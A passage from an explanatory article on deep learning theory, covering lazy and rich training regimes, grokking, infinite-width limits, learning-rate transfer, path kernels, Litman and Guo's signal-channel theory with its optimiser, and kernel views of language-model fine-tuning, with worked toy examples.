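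*From Lazy to Rich* extends this to whole weight matrices, without requiring the initial weights to line up with the task. It tracks the products W₂W₁, W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ instead of W₁ and W₂ themselves. These products satisfy a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation with a known solution. Together they determine the network's outputs, its kernel and the similarity between its hidden representations throughout training. The solution requires whitened inputs, a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and initial weights for which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Ordinary random initial weights come close to meeting the last condition in wide networks.

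The solution shows that a lazy network can still learn something about the task internally. Suppose that b starts at 10 and a at 0, with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1. After training, a is close to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the respective modes. The small layer has learned the relative strengths of all three modes, but it contributes at most 0.16 to the kernel, compared with about 100 from the large layer. The paper calls this a semi-structured lazy regime, in which only the layer with small initial weights becomes specific to the task.

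It also gives a prediction that one can read off the equation for dp/dt. Train a network with q = 0 until p = s, then reverse the target to −s. The product falls towards zero, but its speed is proportional to |p|, so in theory it never gets across. With any other q the speed at p = 0 is |q|s, and the network relearns. (Simulations with q = 0 do eventually escape, because of rounding errors.)

Positive and negative q are no longer symmetric when the network is nonlinear. Which neurons are active then also affects the kernel, and a large positive q can lead to rapid rich learning rather than lazy training. The conservation law still holds for ReLU networks under gradient flow, so the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant for any dataset. Simon and colleagues explain that the law follows from a symmetry in which multiplying a neuron's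 incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent breaks the law slightly.

### Small weights in other architectures

A tanh network can follow a formula for linear networks when its weights are small, because each neuron's input z is then also small and tanh(z) is close to z. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem that covers many architectures.

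Collect all the parameters of neuron i into one list wᵢ. Relabelling the neurons doesn't change the output, so a Taylor expansion around zero weights must treat them all alike. Suppose also that the output is three times differentiable and that its gradient with respect to each neuron vanishes when that neuron's weights are zero. The expansion then becomes

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ,

with an error that is cubic in the weights. The architecture enters only through the matrix A(x), which one can calculate before training. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, the result is the two-layer linear network. For an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, only the value and output weights appear, and the layer simply averages over positions. The query and key weights, which decide where to attend, enter at fourth order. ReLU networks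 fall outside the theorem because of the kink at zero.

The outputs now depend on the weights only through the matrix M = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, whose size doesn't grow with the number of neurons, and the equation for M involves no other information about the weights. So if the inputs to a tanh network span ten dimensions, the quadratic approximation of a network with 12 neurons, suitably rescaled, can match that of any wider network on the training data at every step.

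No general solution exists for M. If the matrices A(x) for all the training inputs share the same eigenvectors, M's diagonal entries zₖ along those eigenvectors obey

dzₖ/dt = zₖ(rₖ − Σⱼ Gₖⱼzⱼ),

which ecologists know as the Lotka–Volterra equation for interacting species. Here rₖ depends on how strongly feature k correlates with the targets, and Gₖⱼ on how much features k and j overlap. If they don't overlap, each zₖ follows its own S-shaped curve and switches on at a time of about ln(1/ε)/rₖ, where ε is its tiny starting value.

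Many such steps can add up to a smooth curve. Let the rates rₖ fall off as k^(−g) and the features' contributions to the loss as k^(−h), with h above 1. By time τ, measured in units of ln(1/ε), the network has learned about the first τ^(1/g) features, those with rₖ above roughly 1/τ. The remaining features contribute a loss proportional to τ^(−(h − 1)/g). With h = 2 and g = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss. Ziyin and colleagues don't claim that this law for training time covers the better-known power laws in dataset or model size.

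The tests used a tanh-like network, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer, each trained with gradient descent, momentum and Adam. With initial weights of typical size 0.01, the quadratic form tracked every network almost exactly, but at 0.2 it visibly failed. The inputs were Gaussian and the targets came from a quadratic form, which favours the theory. The power law appeared in a network that received specially scaled cosine features of the input, but not in a standard network trained on the raw input.

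All of these models are linear or quadratic. Other work, which Simon and colleagues review, keeps the nonlinearity and simplifies the task by using Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only one or a few directions in them. Theorists have proved that networks need fewer examples than kernels on these tasks, because the first layer can turn towards those directions. The formulas for fixed kernels imply that, on inputs with 100 dimensions, a rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of 100³/6, or about 167,000, examples to learn a cubic pattern, even if the pattern involves only one direction.

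### When the kernel turns early and then only grows

A network can leave the lazy regime and still end up as a kernel predictor. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call the mechanism silent alignment. With small initial weights, the kernel's eigenvectors settle while the kernel is still tiny, before the loss has fallen noticeably. After that, only the kernel's overall scale grows.

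The linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose it has one mode with s = 1 and a = b = 0.001. At first, weights along the mode grow as exp(t), while weights in other directions do not change. After three units of time, the weights along the mode are 20 times larger and their contribution to the kernel is 400 times larger. The output is only 0.0004, so the loss has barely changed.

From then on, the kernel can be written as K(t) = g(t)K*, where K* is fixed, and line 3 becomes de/dt = −g(t)K*e. This is the fixed-kernel equation with time rescaled at rate g(t), so all the earlier solutions apply in the rescaled time. Training ends at kernel regression with K*, and the overall scale of K* does not affect the final predictions.

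Atanasov and colleagues observed silent alignment in networks with small initial weights and whitened data, and analysed it mathematically for linear networks. Data that are not whitened can weaken the effect. If silent alignment were common in practice, one could freeze the kernel after a brief early phase, but the steady improvement that Vyas and colleagues measured is evidence against this.

### Grokking

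Sometimes a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data for a long time before it starts to do well. This delayed improvement is called grokking. One explanation is that the network first fits the data in the lazy regime, using its initial representation, and only later enters the rich regime and finds a solution that generalises.

Two copies of the toy network are enough to produce the effect. Let f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and let the true function be x₁. The only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with target 1. Many pairs of coefficients fit it, including the correct pair (1, 0). Start both copies from a = 10 and b = 0, and add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter at a relative rate of 0.001. Solving the equations for a + b and a − b gives

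aᵢbᵢ = ½ k(t) sinh(2xᵢz), with k(t) = 100 exp(−0.002t),

where xᵢ is the training input's coordinate and z is the training error, 1 − f, added up over time. The value of z adjusts so that the network keeps fitting the training example to within about 0.1%. While k is large, z is small, sinh(2xᵢz) is close to 2xᵢz, and the coefficients are proportional to (1, 0.5), which is the lazy solution. As k shrinks, z has to grow, and the sinh then strongly favours the larger coordinate.

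| Time | k | Coefficients | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.81, 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.89, 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 0.034 | 0.96, 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.0045 | 0.98, 0.03 | 0.0014 |

The test error is the average squared error on inputs with independent coordinates of unit variance. The network fits its training example by time 0.1, then learns almost nothing useful for the next 2,000 units of time. Halving the weight decay doubles this delay, and removing it leaves the test error permanently at 0.20. Starting from a = 0.067 instead of 10 removes the delay, because k is then 0.0045 from the beginning.

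So a lazy start followed by slow drift is sufficient for grokking. The toy model doesn't show that this is necessary, or that transformers grok this way. In this example, keeping the weights small also leads towards the correct answer. If the true coefficients had been (0.8, 0.4), the same drift would have increased the test error.

The delayed rich phase in *From Lazy to Rich* resembles grokking but is a different phenomenon. The initial representation in those networks cannot fit the training data, so even the training error stays high until the representation changes.

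Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel instead treat grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order phase transition, a jump between two distinct states like the freezing of water. In such theories, the amount of training data can play the role of temperature. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, describe transitions of this kind, in which a network suddenly specialises to its data as the number of examples grows. Both accounts could be right about the same network, since a jump between states might also be a jump from lazy to rich, but they suggest different experiments. The lazy-to-rich account predicts that a smaller output scale shortens the delay, whereas the phase-transition account is a reason to measure how abruptly the outcome changes with the size of the dataset.

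### Infinite width with learned representations

With the 1/m prefactor, which lets representations change at infinite width, the output of a one-hidden-layer network is an average over neurons, f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ h(x; wⱼ), where h is one neuron's contribution. With the learning rate multiplied by m, each neuron follows

dw/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ ∇h(xᵢ; w).

Neurons affect each other only through the errors eᵢ, which depend on an average over all the neurons. At infinite width, the distribution of the neurons' weights is therefore enough to describe the network, and this distribution follows a deterministic equation. Physicists call this a mean-field description because each particle responds to an average field instead of to every other particle. Around 2018, four groups derived this description for networks with one hidden layer.

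The equation allows neurons to specialise, which a fixed kernel rules out. But it governs a distribution over all possible weights, and generally has to be solved numerically. *From Lazy to Rich* makes the same point about most infinite-width methods beyond the lazy regime, and presents its exact finite-width solutions as the alternative.

Deeper networks are harder to analyse because each layer's neurons respond to inputs that are themselves changing. The maximal-update parameterisation, described earlier as the r = 1/2 end of Karkada's scale, scales the network so that every layer keeps learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the training dynamics of such networks in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). They average over the random initial weights, which replaces each layer's weight table with a table of inner products between hidden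 activities and another of inner products between the gradients passed backwards through the network. Each table has an entry for every pair of training examples and every pair of times, since a neuron's present activity depends on its past.

"Self-consistent" here means that the tables determine how a typical neuron behaves and are themselves averages over typical neurons. One can find them by starting with a guess, simulating neurons, recomputing the tables and repeating until they stop changing. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each table has 100 million entries. For small problems, evaluating the theory's forecast can easily take more computation than training the network.

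Lecture notes by Helias and colleagues study the distribution that the weights settle into after long training with added noise, rather than the time course of training. This approach is equivalent to Bayesian inference. The notes let the network's width and the number of examples grow in proportion, so that there are always enough data to influence the representation. They follow work by Rubin and colleagues that connects two ways theorists have described this influence.

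In the simpler description, learning multiplies the infinite-width kernel by a single number. This can't change the order of the modes, and without noise or a ridge it can't change the predictions either. In the more flexible description, learning can change the kernel's shape. For the two nearly identical inputs from earlier, the average mode had an eigenvalue of 1.98 and the difference mode 0.02, a ratio of 99. Multiplying the kernel by ten leaves that ratio unchanged. Adding 0.5 to the difference mode's eigenvalue alone, which a network might do if the targets depend on that difference, cuts the ratio to under 4.

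Simon and colleagues note that an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so a theory of that limit cannot explain how loss depends on model size. Letting width and data grow together also addresses this objection to earlier limits.

### Learning rates that transfer across width

The most useful result of this work is a rule for choosing learning rates. Large networks are expensive to train, so researchers want to find a good learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This fails under ordinary settings, and the simplest linear network shows why.

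Let f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx be a network with m hidden neurons. Common software would draw each aⱼ with variance 1 and each bⱼ with variance 1/m. At x = 1, the kernel is the sum of all the squared weights, about m + 1. The learning rate limit is two divided by the kernel, or about 0.02 at width 100 and 0.0002 at width 10,000, so a rate that works on the smaller network can be a hundred times too large for the larger one.

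If we instead divide the output by m, draw both sets of weights with variance 1, and use a learning rate of η₀m, the kernel is about 2/m. Its product with the learning rate is 2η₀ at every width, so the limit is always η₀ = 1. This is the maximal-update parameterisation for a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, each layer's learning rate is the product of a constant that we tune on a small network and a power of the width that we derive from theory.

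The rule also works for networks far more complex than linear ones. Simon and colleagues point to experiments by Yang and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as width increased under standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under the maximal-update parameterisation, as predicted.

The theory behind it is less complete than its practical success suggests. It guarantees that the best learning rate converges as width goes to infinity, but not that it has nearly converged at the widths people use, which are far smaller than their datasets. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. Depth is also a problem. In very deep residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to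 a running total, each layer's contribution can be divided by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Both choices have sensible limits, but transformers trained under them reach different solutions, and theorists don't yet agree on which limit matters more.

### What the theory has achieved

Simon and colleagues see these results as the start of a mechanics of learning, by analogy with the branches of physics. They want a theory that uses the equations of training to predict average quantities, such as the loss, without following every weight. Their evidence includes the solvable models, the infinite-width limits, the transfer of learning rates, and regularities found by experiment, such as the edge of stability. A belief they call the discretisation hypothesis underlies much of this work. It holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a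 weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that can't be obtained in any other way.

Lawrence Chan was unconvinced by their paper when he reviewed it on the forum LessWrong in *Quick Paper Review*. He thinks the field has mostly used theory to explain facts that experimenters already knew, and has given practitioners little. He calls the maximal-update parameterisation the notable exception, but thinks researchers could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had told him that such theories were no help with large language models. He also finds the programme modest because its goals don't include identifying which algorithm a particular network has learned.

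A commenter replied that the theory is impressive, but that its failure to connect with frontier models suggests the missing piece is a theory of data. Chan answered that theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016. He argued that generalisation must depend on the learning procedure as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset.

Within days he published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite width mainly with the lazy limit, and had thought of the maximal-update parameterisation as one researcher's isolated achievement. On rereading, he found that the parameterisation grew out of several years of work on how signals pass through random networks. He now credits the mean-field tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. He still thinks it far from established that theory can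 explain why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn.

Chan's first complaint conflates whether a theory predicts anything with whether anyone needs the prediction. The S-shaped curves give the time of each step before training starts, a prediction that could prove wrong, so they do more than explain known plateaus after the fact. But they do this for whitened data and nearly linear networks, which practitioners don't use. Learning-rate transfer gives testable predictions that practitioners need. It manages this by predicting only how the best learning rate changes with width, not what the network will learn. A harder test would be to use only the data and architecture to predict the exponents with which loss falls as models and datasets grow. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing framework can do this reliably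 in realistic settings.

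## Exact formulas that follow the kernel through a training run

Even if the kernel changes, integrating line 3 of the original derivation over a run of length T gives an exact formula for the final prediction,

f(x, T) = f(x, 0) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt,

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Like line 3 itself, the formula needs a record of the kernel and the errors throughout the run.

### Path kernels

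Pedro Domingos built on this formula in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). He defined the path kernel Q(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which adds up the similarity of two inputs over the whole run, and rewrote the prediction as

f(x, T) = f(x, 0) + Σᵢ aᵢ Q(x, xᵢ).

Each weight aᵢ is an average of −eᵢ(t) over the run, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). Domingos concluded that a trained network in effect stores its training examples and predicts by comparing new inputs with them.

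His title includes "approximately" because the formula assumes gradient flow, while real training takes finite steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the approximation. A gradient step moves the parameters along a straight line. The formula gives the exact change in the prediction if the new input's gradient is averaged along that line instead of taken at the start of the step.

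Neither version is kernel regression in the usual sense, because the weight aᵢ in the path kernel formula depends on the input x, as Domingos acknowledges, while kernel regression uses the same weights K⁻¹y for every new input. Suppose a run has two phases of one time unit each, and the output on a training example is too low by 0.8 on average in the first phase and by 0.2 in the second. Input A has a kernel value of 1 with that example in the first phase and 0 in the second, and input B has the reverse. Both have a path kernel value of 1, but training raises the prediction by 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B, so the example has a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

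Letting the weights vary with x removes most of what made kernel regression predictable, because almost any function can then be written as a weighted sum of kernel values. With a fixed kernel and the same weights for every x, the learned function has to be a weighted sum of n known functions, and the learnability budget and the test error formula follow from that constraint. The path kernel also depends on the labels, since they affect how the parameters move.

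### The signal channel and the reservoir

Elon Litman and Gabe Guo also follow the changing kernel in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), but they track whole patterns of error rather than single examples. Let K(t) be the kernel table over the training set at time t, and let P(t) be the matrix that turns the initial errors into the errors at time t, so e(t) = P(t)e(0). Their central object is the cumulative dissipation operator

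W = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)ᵀ K(t) P(t) dt.

The training loss falls over the run by exactly e(0)ᵀWe(0). For the squared loss ½Σeᵢ², the integral simplifies to W = ½(I − P(T)ᵀP(T)). The run completely removes error patterns with eigenvalue ½ under W and leaves those with eigenvalue 0 untouched. Control theorists call this construction the observability Gramian.

Litman and Guo call the range of W the signal channel and the patterns with Wh = 0 the reservoir. They prove that error in the reservoir can't affect any test prediction. Their short proof uses the fact that hᵀWh is the integral over time of the squared speed at which a pattern h would move the parameters. If the integral is zero, the speed is zero throughout the run, so the pattern never moves the parameters and can't change any prediction. The same argument works for optimisers that rescale the gradient, as long as W includes the rescaling.

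For example, suppose the training set contains the same photograph twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 0. The two outputs are always equal and settle at 0.5. The difference between the labels lies in the reservoir because the parameter changes it produces through the two copies cancel exactly.

Error in the reservoir never shrinks, so it remains in the training error at the end. If a network fits every label exactly, then none of its initial error was in the reservoir, and any noise it has memorised is in the signal channel. Litman and Guo describe benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well, as noise sitting in the reservoir when the network fits the data, but this can't be literally true for the squared loss.

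Memorised noise can also be harmless because its effects on a test prediction cancel out. Suppose a fixed kernel has the table [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]] on two training points and kernel values of (1, 1) with a test input. Each training point shares a component of size 1 with every other input and has a private component of size 0.1. Both true values are 0.5, and the noisy labels are 1 and 0. By time 50 the network has fitted 99.3% of the difference between the labels, and the eigenvalue of W for that difference is almost ½. The difference doesn't affect the test prediction, which ends at 0.476, close to the truth.

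Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, makes this distinction precise by writing a pattern's squared effect on test outputs as the product of the loss that training removed along the pattern and the efficiency with which the pattern transfers to test inputs. A pattern can have almost no effect on test outputs because either factor is small. The reservoir theorem covers only patterns whose first factor is exactly zero. For patterns where this factor is small but nonzero, Litman and Guo prove a bound, but it includes a constant that depends on the test inputs and may be large.

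### From training outputs to test outputs

For the squared loss, Litman and Guo prove that the change in the test outputs over any part of a training run equals a matrix A times the change in the training outputs. The proof does not require the kernel to stay constant.

With a fixed kernel, A is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹. For the two nearly identical inputs from earlier, and the test input with kernel values 0.99 and 0.97, A is (0.995, −0.005). At every point in training, the test prediction has moved by 0.995 times the change in the prediction at the first training point minus 0.005 times the change at the second. When the kernel changes, A differs between stretches of training, and calculating it for a stretch requires the gradients at the training and test inputs throughout that stretch.

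Litman and Guo checked the theorem on a network far outside the lazy regime. The change in its kernel, measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue, peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and settled at 2.4 times. The test changes calculated from A had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones and a relative error of 0.165.

An exact theorem should give a relative error of zero, so the 0.165 must come from a gap between the theorem's conditions and the calculation. The error could come from training in finite steps when the theorem assumes gradient flow, or from recording the kernel only at intervals when the integrals need it at every moment. It could also come from calculating A, which requires inverting a matrix that can be close to singular and so magnifies small errors. Because the theorem is an identity along the run, the check tests only how accurately one can compute the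 operators.

The identity is also easy to over-interpret, because A applies to the run that produced it, and changing the labels changes the run. Litman and Guo split the test error into a part due to the clean labels and a part due to label noise, using operators from the noisy run for both. This can mislead, as the toy network abx shows. Suppose the network starts from a = b = 0.1, with a clean target of 0.5 and label noise of 0.5, so it trains towards 1. At time 2.3 its output at x = 1 is 0.501, and the split attributes 0.253 of this to the initial output and the clean target. A network trained on the clean target would have reached only 0.085 by then. The noise made the kernel grow faster, which sped up the learning of the clean part too.

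With other losses, such as cross-entropy, the training changes may not fully determine the test changes. Litman and Guo bound the part left undetermined for smooth networks on densely sampled data, but the bound weakens quickly as the inputs vary in more independent ways. With 20 such ways, the network must be smooth to more than ten derivatives in its input for the bound to improve with more data. They note that the result is mainly informative for low-dimensional data.

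### Does the theory explain why networks learn signal?

Litman, posting as elonlit on Hacker News, invited comments on the theory in *A Theory of Deep Learning*. A commenter, refulgentis, asked why stochastic gradient descent would put signal in the signal channel and noise in the reservoir. The commenter wrote that the account is close to circular if the answer is that the reservoir is defined as whatever doesn't transfer to test data.

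W depends only on the training inputs and the run, and it is a theorem that the reservoir has no effect on test data, so the definition isn't circular. But the theorem doesn't specify which patterns end up where, so the commenter's question still needs an answer.

Litman and Guo answer it with an argument about minibatches, the small random sets of examples used in each step. They split each step into its expected value, or drift, and a random fluctuation. Let η be the learning rate, b the batch size, n the number of training examples and T the training time. The fluctuations partly cancel, so their total effect on test predictions grows only as √(ηT/b). Drift along a real signal accumulates in proportion to T. Drift along a pure-noise pattern, one whose average gradient over fresh data is zero, contributes at most on the order of T/√n. Ignoring constants, noise should therefore be smaller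 than signal in a long run by a factor of roughly √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples.

The 1/√n bound depends on the assumption that replacing any two training examples changes the relevant gradients by an amount of order 1/n. Learning theorists have long used this kind of stability to prove that a method generalises, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

Minibatch noise also can't explain most of the effect once training reuses its data. A wrong label pushes the average gradient in much the same direction every epoch until the network fits it, so memorisation is part of the drift. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, switching to full batches, which have no sampling fluctuation, hardly changed how fast networks improved with more data.

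Litman and Guo's own experiment with 20% wrong labels supports the commenter's concern. The training loss vanished while the test loss grew, and the signal channel contained both the clean structure and the wrong labels. Litman and Guo respond by ranking patterns according to how much loss training removed per unit of complexity. In this ranking, about five patterns stood out, and the rest fell away by six orders of magnitude. But the ranking depends on the choice of complexity measure, which the training equations don't determine.

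The theory also can't be used to forecast in the rich regime, because Litman and Guo calculate W and A by solving differential equations forwards and backwards along a recorded run. W is available in advance only when the kernel is fixed. Another commenter in the elonlit thread, prideout, wanted a theory that could predict scaling laws rather than describe them, and compared the field's present state to Kepler's astronomy before Newton.

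### An optimiser derived from the theory

The same operators lead to a training rule that one can test. Take a batch of b examples and ask how much the loss on one of them would fall after a small step based only on the others. Litman and Guo average this over the batch and obtain, for each parameter, an improvement proportional to

μ² − σ²/(b − 1),

where μ is the mean of the examples' gradients for that parameter and σ² is their variance. Their rule updates the parameter only if this is positive.

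For example, if four examples have gradients of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, so the expression is 1 − 2/3 and the parameter moves. With gradients of 5, 1, −1 and −1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 6, so the expression is 1 − 2 and the parameter does not move. An ordinary gradient step would be the same in both cases, even though a single example dominates the mean in the second.

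In practice, they add the rule to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They estimate the variance with a running average and replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. This requires storing an extra vector. Adam normally stores two such vectors, so the optimiser's own memory grows by half, although the abstract describes the extra vector as adding no overhead.

They compared the rule with AdamW in three settings. The first was a physics-informed network, which learns to satisfy a differential equation, in this case for a wave moving at constant speed from a noisy starting shape. The second was grokking in a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97 from a quarter of all cases. The third was fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers with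 one marked as better. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs.

| Task | Measure | AdamW | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave equation | Iterations to reach 40% relative error | 2.4 times as many | Baseline for comparison |
| Division modulo 97 | Steps to reach 95% test accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Preference fine-tuning | Final accuracy on preferences | 0.566 | 0.641 |

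In the fine-tuning test, the model's implied rewards also stayed about three times closer to those of the original model. These gains are useful, but they come from small problems chosen because ordinary training was known to overfit or generalise late on them. All three results come from Litman and Guo's own experiments, and a commenter in the elonlit thread thought verifying the optimiser would be a meaningful contribution by itself.

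The comparisons also don't rule out simpler explanations. Litman and Guo ran AdamW at its best learning rate for the wave equation, but for the other two tasks they kept the optimiser settings fixed and changed only the rule. The rule can only shrink the gradient part of an update, so it acts partly like a lower learning rate. A lower learning rate alone would keep a fine-tuned model closer to the original. The rule doesn't shrink the weight decay, which therefore becomes stronger relative to the gradient. In the earlier toy model of grokking, stronger weight decay shortened the delay. Tuning AdamW's learning rate and weight decay separately for each task would show how much of the improvement remains.

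The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the grokking run either. It holds to first order in the step size and for batches that are independent of the training so far. The division task has only about 2,300 training examples, so a run of 5,950 steps has to reuse them.

### Long delays with a constant kernel

Litman and Guo describe grokking as signal moving from the reservoir into the signal channel as the kernel changes, and the toy model in the previous section also depended on a changing kernel. But Amir proves that the delay between low training loss and low test error can be arbitrarily long even if the kernel never changes. Two eigenmodes with very different learning rates are enough, if the slow one contributes little to the training loss but a lot to the test error.

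Linear regression is enough to show this. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and let the true function be x₁ + x₂. The four training inputs are (±1, ±0.01), so they hardly vary in the second coordinate, while new inputs have independent coordinates of unit variance. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives the following errors.

| Time | Mean squared training error | Mean squared test error |
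|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0001 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.135 |
| 30,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.0025 |

The model fits the training data by time 10 and generalises thousands of time units later. Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 makes the delay a hundred times longer. The features are the raw inputs, so the model has no representation to learn.

The test error in this example falls gradually, whereas the accuracy in published grokking curves often jumps. Amir shows that a constant kernel can also produce the jump. A classifier gets a test example right when the margin, its output in favour of the correct class, is above zero. If many margins cross zero at nearly the same time, accuracy rises abruptly even though the outputs change smoothly. Suppose the margins are −c + 1 − exp(−0.0001t), with c between 0.49 and 0.51 across examples. Accuracy is 0% until about t = 6,730 and 100% from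 about t = 7,130, and each margin rises by only 0.02 over that interval. In Amir's construction, the delay grows without limit, while the interval over which accuracy rises and the change in test error during it both shrink to zero.

A delayed, sudden rise in test accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has entered the rich regime. Showing that it has requires measuring the kernel or the hidden representations during the delay.

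Amir also shows that a pattern can become visible at test time without improving predictions. Let r be the list of test errors and d the change that training makes to the test outputs. The squared error changes by 2r·d + ‖d‖², so it falls only if 2r·d < −‖d‖². Whether it falls can depend on the test inputs. In the earlier toy model of grokking, the network first learned coefficients of 0.80 and 0.40 when the true ones were 1 and 0. Its predictions are perfect on inputs whose second coordinate is always half the first, but their mean squared error is 0.20 on inputs with independent coordinates.

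Even a complete record of a network's outputs, gradients and losses on the training set throughout training doesn't determine how its output changes at other inputs. Litman and Guo prove this by constructing two networks with identical records but different changes in output at an input outside the training set. They add to one network a term that is zero at every training input and nonzero at the chosen test input. Their method of estimating test error without a validation set is compatible with this result, because it estimates only an average over new examples and assumes that these come from the same distribution as the training data.

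## Fine-tuning of pretrained networks

Practitioners often take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from random weights, because the representations learned in the earlier training, or pretraining, are useful for the new task. The fixed-kernel theory seems unable to explain this benefit, called transfer learning.

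*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that hidden neurons and the kernel hardly change in a network that stays lazy from random initialisation, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance at the start. Pretraining such a network can pass on only a different starting function.

In the fixed-kernel solution, the starting function affects the trained model only through the part of it that remains after training. Suppose a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is pretrained until it computes x₁ + x₂, and the new task has a single training example, x = (1, 0). If the new target function is also x₁ + x₂, the model is already right. If it is −(x₁ + x₂), training changes w₁ to −1 and leaves w₂ at 1. The mean squared error on inputs with independent coordinates of unit variance is then 4, compared with 1 for a model that started from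 zero. Pretraining has made the new task harder, even though both tasks depend on the same sum. In the comments, the post's author reaches a similar conclusion, that a fixed kernel does the minimum possible transfer and that flipping the target's sign can make the transfer harmful.

### Linearising at the pretrained weights

The objection does not apply if pretraining happens in the rich regime and we compute the kernel afterwards. Suppose pretraining gives the network the kernel K(x, x′) = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁′ + x₂′), an extreme case in which its gradients depend on the input only through the sum x₁ + x₂. Training on the same single example with target −1 now produces the function −(x₁ + x₂), which is exactly right. The kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning, but it already reflects what the network learned in pretraining.

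This distinction comes up in the LessWrong discussion when a commenter cites a study by Maddox and colleagues as evidence that tangent kernels can transfer. The post's author replies that Maddox and colleagues computed the kernel only after training the network normally. The objection to random kernels therefore still stands, but the study supports the idea that a kernel taken after pretraining can be useful. When asked, the author agrees that fine-tuning could be modelled as movement in the tangent space around the pretrained weights.

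Fine-tuning may also be lazier than pretraining, because a pretrained network may already do fairly well on the new task, and the output-scale criterion implies that small initial errors favour lazy training.

### Language models with a prompt

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model pretrained to fill in missing words. The experiments used 14 text classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

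Standard fine-tuning for classification adds a new output layer to the model. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead turns the task into a missing-word problem. To classify a film review, one adds "It was ___." and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. This gives 79.0% accuracy on the SST-2 set of film reviews before any fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues prove that prompt-based fine-tuning becomes lazy at infinite width if the task is close enough to pretraining. "Close enough" means that the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider, so an infinitely wide model must solve the task perfectly without fine-tuning. As a rough check, they compared RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. The average derivative fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. This gives the assumption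 little support at these sizes, though the test is not clean because RoBERTa-large is deeper as well as wider.

The theorem is therefore less informative than their measurements. The results below use 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent. The last column gives the average relative change in a kernel entry between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks.

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | Accuracy with the pretrained kernel | Kernel change |
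|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 66% |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6% | 86.4% | 37% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 92.9% | 91.4% | 104% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 75% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 963% |

The kernel came close to fine-tuning on the first three tasks, although its entries changed by 37% to 104%. "Nearly fixed" is a generous description of that. Some of the change may be harmless growth in the kernel's overall size, but the average doesn't separate changes in scale from changes in shape. SNLI's kernel changed less than Subj's, yet its accuracy gap was eight times larger. (TREC's average is unreliable because the change varied enormously between training sets.)

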